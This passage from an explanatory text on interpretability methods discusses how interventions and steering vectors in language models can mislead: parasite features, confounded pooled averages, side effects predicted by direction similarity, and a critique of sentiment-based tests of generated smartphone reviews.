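On the left, 3 is the distance from a height of 2 to the threshold at −1, and 1.8 is the smallest difference between the topics. On the right, 1 is the distance from any sentence to its nearest threshold, and 0.2 is the largest difference within a topic. Any λ between 1.67 and 5 works. If entertainment sentences instead ranged from 0.5 to 1.5 and food sentences from −1.5 to −0.5, λ would have to be both above 3 and below 1, so this construction would fail. The theorem requires two tight, well-separated groups and a direction that reliably changes the output. The two directions can be perpendicular but not parallel.

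The model doesn't need to connect topic with sentiment, because the map supplies the connection. Sutter and colleagues call the result a parasite feature. One way to detect it is to check where unaltered sentences lie. In the sketch, those on both topics span the same range of heights. By contrast, Sutter and colleagues also trained a map on a rule that language models do follow, that plural subjects take plural verbs. In that case, the unaltered singular and plural sentences already lay in the regions with the matching predictions.

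Removing the directions from the model is another way to check whether it uses them. In two-digit addition, Sutter and colleagues found a map that appeared to control whether Llama carries a one to the tens digit. Removing the two dimensions the map used lowered accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%, although other parts of the model might have compensated. They also trained maps that used the same carry signal to change the answer by any amount from 1 to 9, with at least 96.6% accuracy. Successfully changing the answer by 10 is therefore weak evidence that the model uses this signal to carry.

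### Why a pooled average hides the problem

Someone could train a similar intervention by accident if topic and sentiment are correlated in the data. Suppose a collection has equal numbers of positive and negative reviews, with 90% of the positive reviews about entertainment and 90% of the negative reviews about food. An analyst trains an intervention to transfer sentiment and tests it on random pairs of a positive source and a negative base. Suppose also that the intervention responds only to topic, and that changing the topic shifts the log-odds by 3.6.

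| Positive source | Negative base | Share of pairs | Change in log-odds of "positive" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entertainment | Food | 81% | +3.6 |
| Either topic | Same topic as source | 18% | 0 |
| Food | Entertainment | 1% | −3.6 |
| All pairs | All pairs | 100% | +2.9 |

The intervention does nothing when the topics match and works backwards when a food review is the source for an entertainment review. The pooled result still looks like a success, since "positive" becomes about 18 times more probable relative to "negative". Testing on new reviews won't reveal the problem if topic and sentiment are correlated in those too. In a balanced test set, where topic and sentiment are unrelated, the average effect would be zero.

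An average can hide failures even when there is no known category to split the results by. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) describes a 2024 finding by Tan and colleagues that the same steering vector strongly affects some samples, has no effect on others and moves some the wrong way.

The sentiment experiment measures next-word probabilities and doesn't produce edited sentences. Nudging also works differently. It has no source sentence, and with a linear score, the same vector both measures the property and determines the move. Sutter and colleagues prove that parasite features can arise when one vector does both, though under stricter conditions. They only speculate that classifiers trained on hidden vectors could cause similar trouble. The subject of the decoded text can also change. When Mueller and colleagues edited toward a Shakespeare score,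 a sentence about water quality became one about the king of Gloucester. A split by topic should therefore use the topic of both the original and the edited text.

### Overlapping directions

Side effects are easier to predict when two properties have similar directions. In *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models*, Kozlowski and Boutyline (2026) built 32 directions for opposites such as beautiful–ugly and soft–hard, each by averaging the differences between the hidden vectors of ten antonym pairs. They then moved the vectors of 360 words along one direction and asked the model to choose between the opposites of another. For example, moving "piano" towards "beautiful" also makes the model more likely to call it "soft".

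The size of the side effect was roughly proportional to the cosine similarity of the two directions, as geometry suggests. Moving a vector a distance d along one direction changes its position along another by d times the cosine of the angle between them. Kozlowski and Boutyline moved each vector by a third of its length. With a cosine similarity of 0.3, its position along the other direction changes by about a tenth of its length, or 30% of the intended change. The model's answers largely followed this pattern, even though later layers process the vector further and could have disrupted it.

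Earlier experiments that moved word embeddings at the model's input showed the same relation. For instance, moving "winter" towards "beautiful" also made a model more likely to call it "kind". In the smallest model, the side effects for the most similar directions averaged about 10 percentage points.

These overlaps resemble human associations. In a survey of 1,750 people in the United States, the scales whose ratings correlated most strongly tended to have similar directions in the models. A side effect like "soft" may therefore reflect how people think about beautiful things, but it is still drift if the editor wanted to change only beauty. Side effects were much smaller in the 70-billion-parameter Llama than in the 3-billion one, but the intended effects were also much smaller, so it isn't clear that a larger model avoids the problem.

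Kozlowski and Boutyline also measure predictions, specifically a forced choice between two words. The evidence is less encouraging on whether the similarity of two directions predicts side effects in whole passages.

### Side effects in generated answers

Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, measured side effects in text written by three language models. Like Feldman and colleagues, they added a fixed direction to the model's hidden vectors as it wrote. They did this for about 50 behaviours that they could reliably steer, such as thoroughness. They generated answers at five steering strengths, and a separate language model rated each answer from 1 to 4 on 67 behaviours.

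Between 33% and 50% of behaviour pairs showed a statistically significant side effect, typically of 0.20 to 0.25 points. Random directions changed the ratings by only about 0.007 points, so merely disturbing the model doesn't explain these effects. Cosine similarity accounted for at most 19% of the variation in side effects, and the best of several refined versions accounted for 23%.

Side effects aren't always symmetric. With one model, steering towards thoroughness made the answers disclose more uncertainty, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made them less thorough. In 18% to 26% of the pairs in which each behaviour significantly affected the other, one effect was positive and the other negative. The cosine similarity between two directions is the same in either order, so it can't predict both effects in these pairs.

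These results are compatible with Kozlowski and Boutyline's because the tasks are very different. A forced choice ends after one word about one object, whereas in a longer answer each word influences the next and a behaviour such as thoroughness affects the whole structure. An editor therefore can't assume from the angle alone that a small angle will produce a particular side effect in the decoded text, or that a right angle will produce none.

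A single scale, from brief to elaborate answers, accounted for about 64% of the variation in the side effects. Steering one behaviour often made answers more explanatory overall, much as the score in the earlier two-dimensional example added length along with formality. But response length accounted for at most 19% of the measured side effects, so checking only word count would miss most of them.

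A second judge model's ratings agreed closely with the first's, but people who rated the answers without knowing how they had been steered reproduced the judge's ordering for only four of 15 main behaviours. The exact number of side effects may therefore depend on the judges.

### Changing a rating, a price or a brand

Another way to test an edit is to change attributes that shouldn't affect the intended property. *The Mouth Is Not the Brain* (Niimi, 2026) does this with generated smartphone reviews. One network learns which ratings, prices, brands and other attributes occur together in Amazon reviews. A second network turns the first network's internal state into vectors that guide GPT-2 as it writes a review. Niimi changed one attribute at a time and used VADER to score the sentiment of the generated text from −1 to 1. Each row of the table uses 500 samples.

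| Changed attribute | Mean sentiment before | Mean sentiment after |
|---|---|---|
| Rating, from 5 to 1 | 0.845 | −0.005 |
| Price, from highest to lowest | 0.539 | 0.525 |
| Brand, from Apple to Samsung | 0.494 | 0.490 |

Only the change of rating had a significant effect. This is good evidence that changing an arbitrary input isn't enough to lower the sentiment. Unlike the evidence from Sutter's and Kozlowski's experiments, it also comes from finished text.

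However, Niimi measured only sentiment, so the test doesn't show whether the new price or brand affected the text at all. If the price had no effect on GPT-2's output, changing it would leave the sentiment unchanged too. Counting how often the reviews call a phone cheap or name its brand would help to rule this out. Niimi also didn't test whether changing the rating changes the topic. A lower rating might reduce sentiment partly by changing the subject, for example from the phone's screen to a dishonest seller, and the VADER score wouldn't distinguish this from a more negative opinion of the screen.

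### Equal means with different distributions

A mean of −0.005 suggests that the reviews became neutral, but Niimi's plot of the ratings shows otherwise. It compares three groups:

- Reviews with high ratings cluster near the top of the scale, with a mean of 0.845.
- Naturally occurring samples with low ratings have two peaks, near −0.75 and +0.75.
- Reviews generated after the rating was changed to 1 have a distribution that Niimi describes as highly similar to that of the low-rated group.

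Few of the changed reviews therefore score close to the near-zero mean. If the two peaks are about equal, VADER rates roughly half of the changed reviews as strongly positive. Niimi suggests that negative reviews can contain sarcasm or positive words about what the buyer had expected. VADER relies on a list of words, so it could easily misclassify such reviews, and the same errors in both groups would make their distributions look alike.

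Comparing whole distributions is still better than comparing means. If 250 reviews score −0.75 and 250 score +0.75, their mean is zero, the same as for 500 lukewarm reviews that all score zero. A generator that produced only lukewarm reviews would match the mean of the low-rated group without producing reviews like those in the group.

Niimi concludes from smoothed curves that the distributions match, but reports no statistical test. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test would measure the largest gap between the two groups in the share of reviews below any given score. With 500 reviews per group, a gap of about 9 percentage points would be significant at the 5% level. If 60% of the changed reviews and 50% of the low-rated ones were in the negative peak, the test would detect the difference, although the two curves might look much the same.

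It is also unclear whether people wrote the reviews in the low-rated group or the system generated them from real low-rated profiles. If the system generated them, a match would show that changing a rating to 1 has the same effect as starting with a rating of 1, but not that the output resembles real one-star reviews.

The average grades of Wibisono and Wang's nudged comments are ambiguous in the same way. An average toxicity of 0.1 could mean that every comment is at 0.1, or that 90% are harmless and 10% are as toxic as possible. In the test that made formal comments less formal, every comment may have become moderately informal, or nearly half may have fallen to zero while the rest didn't change.
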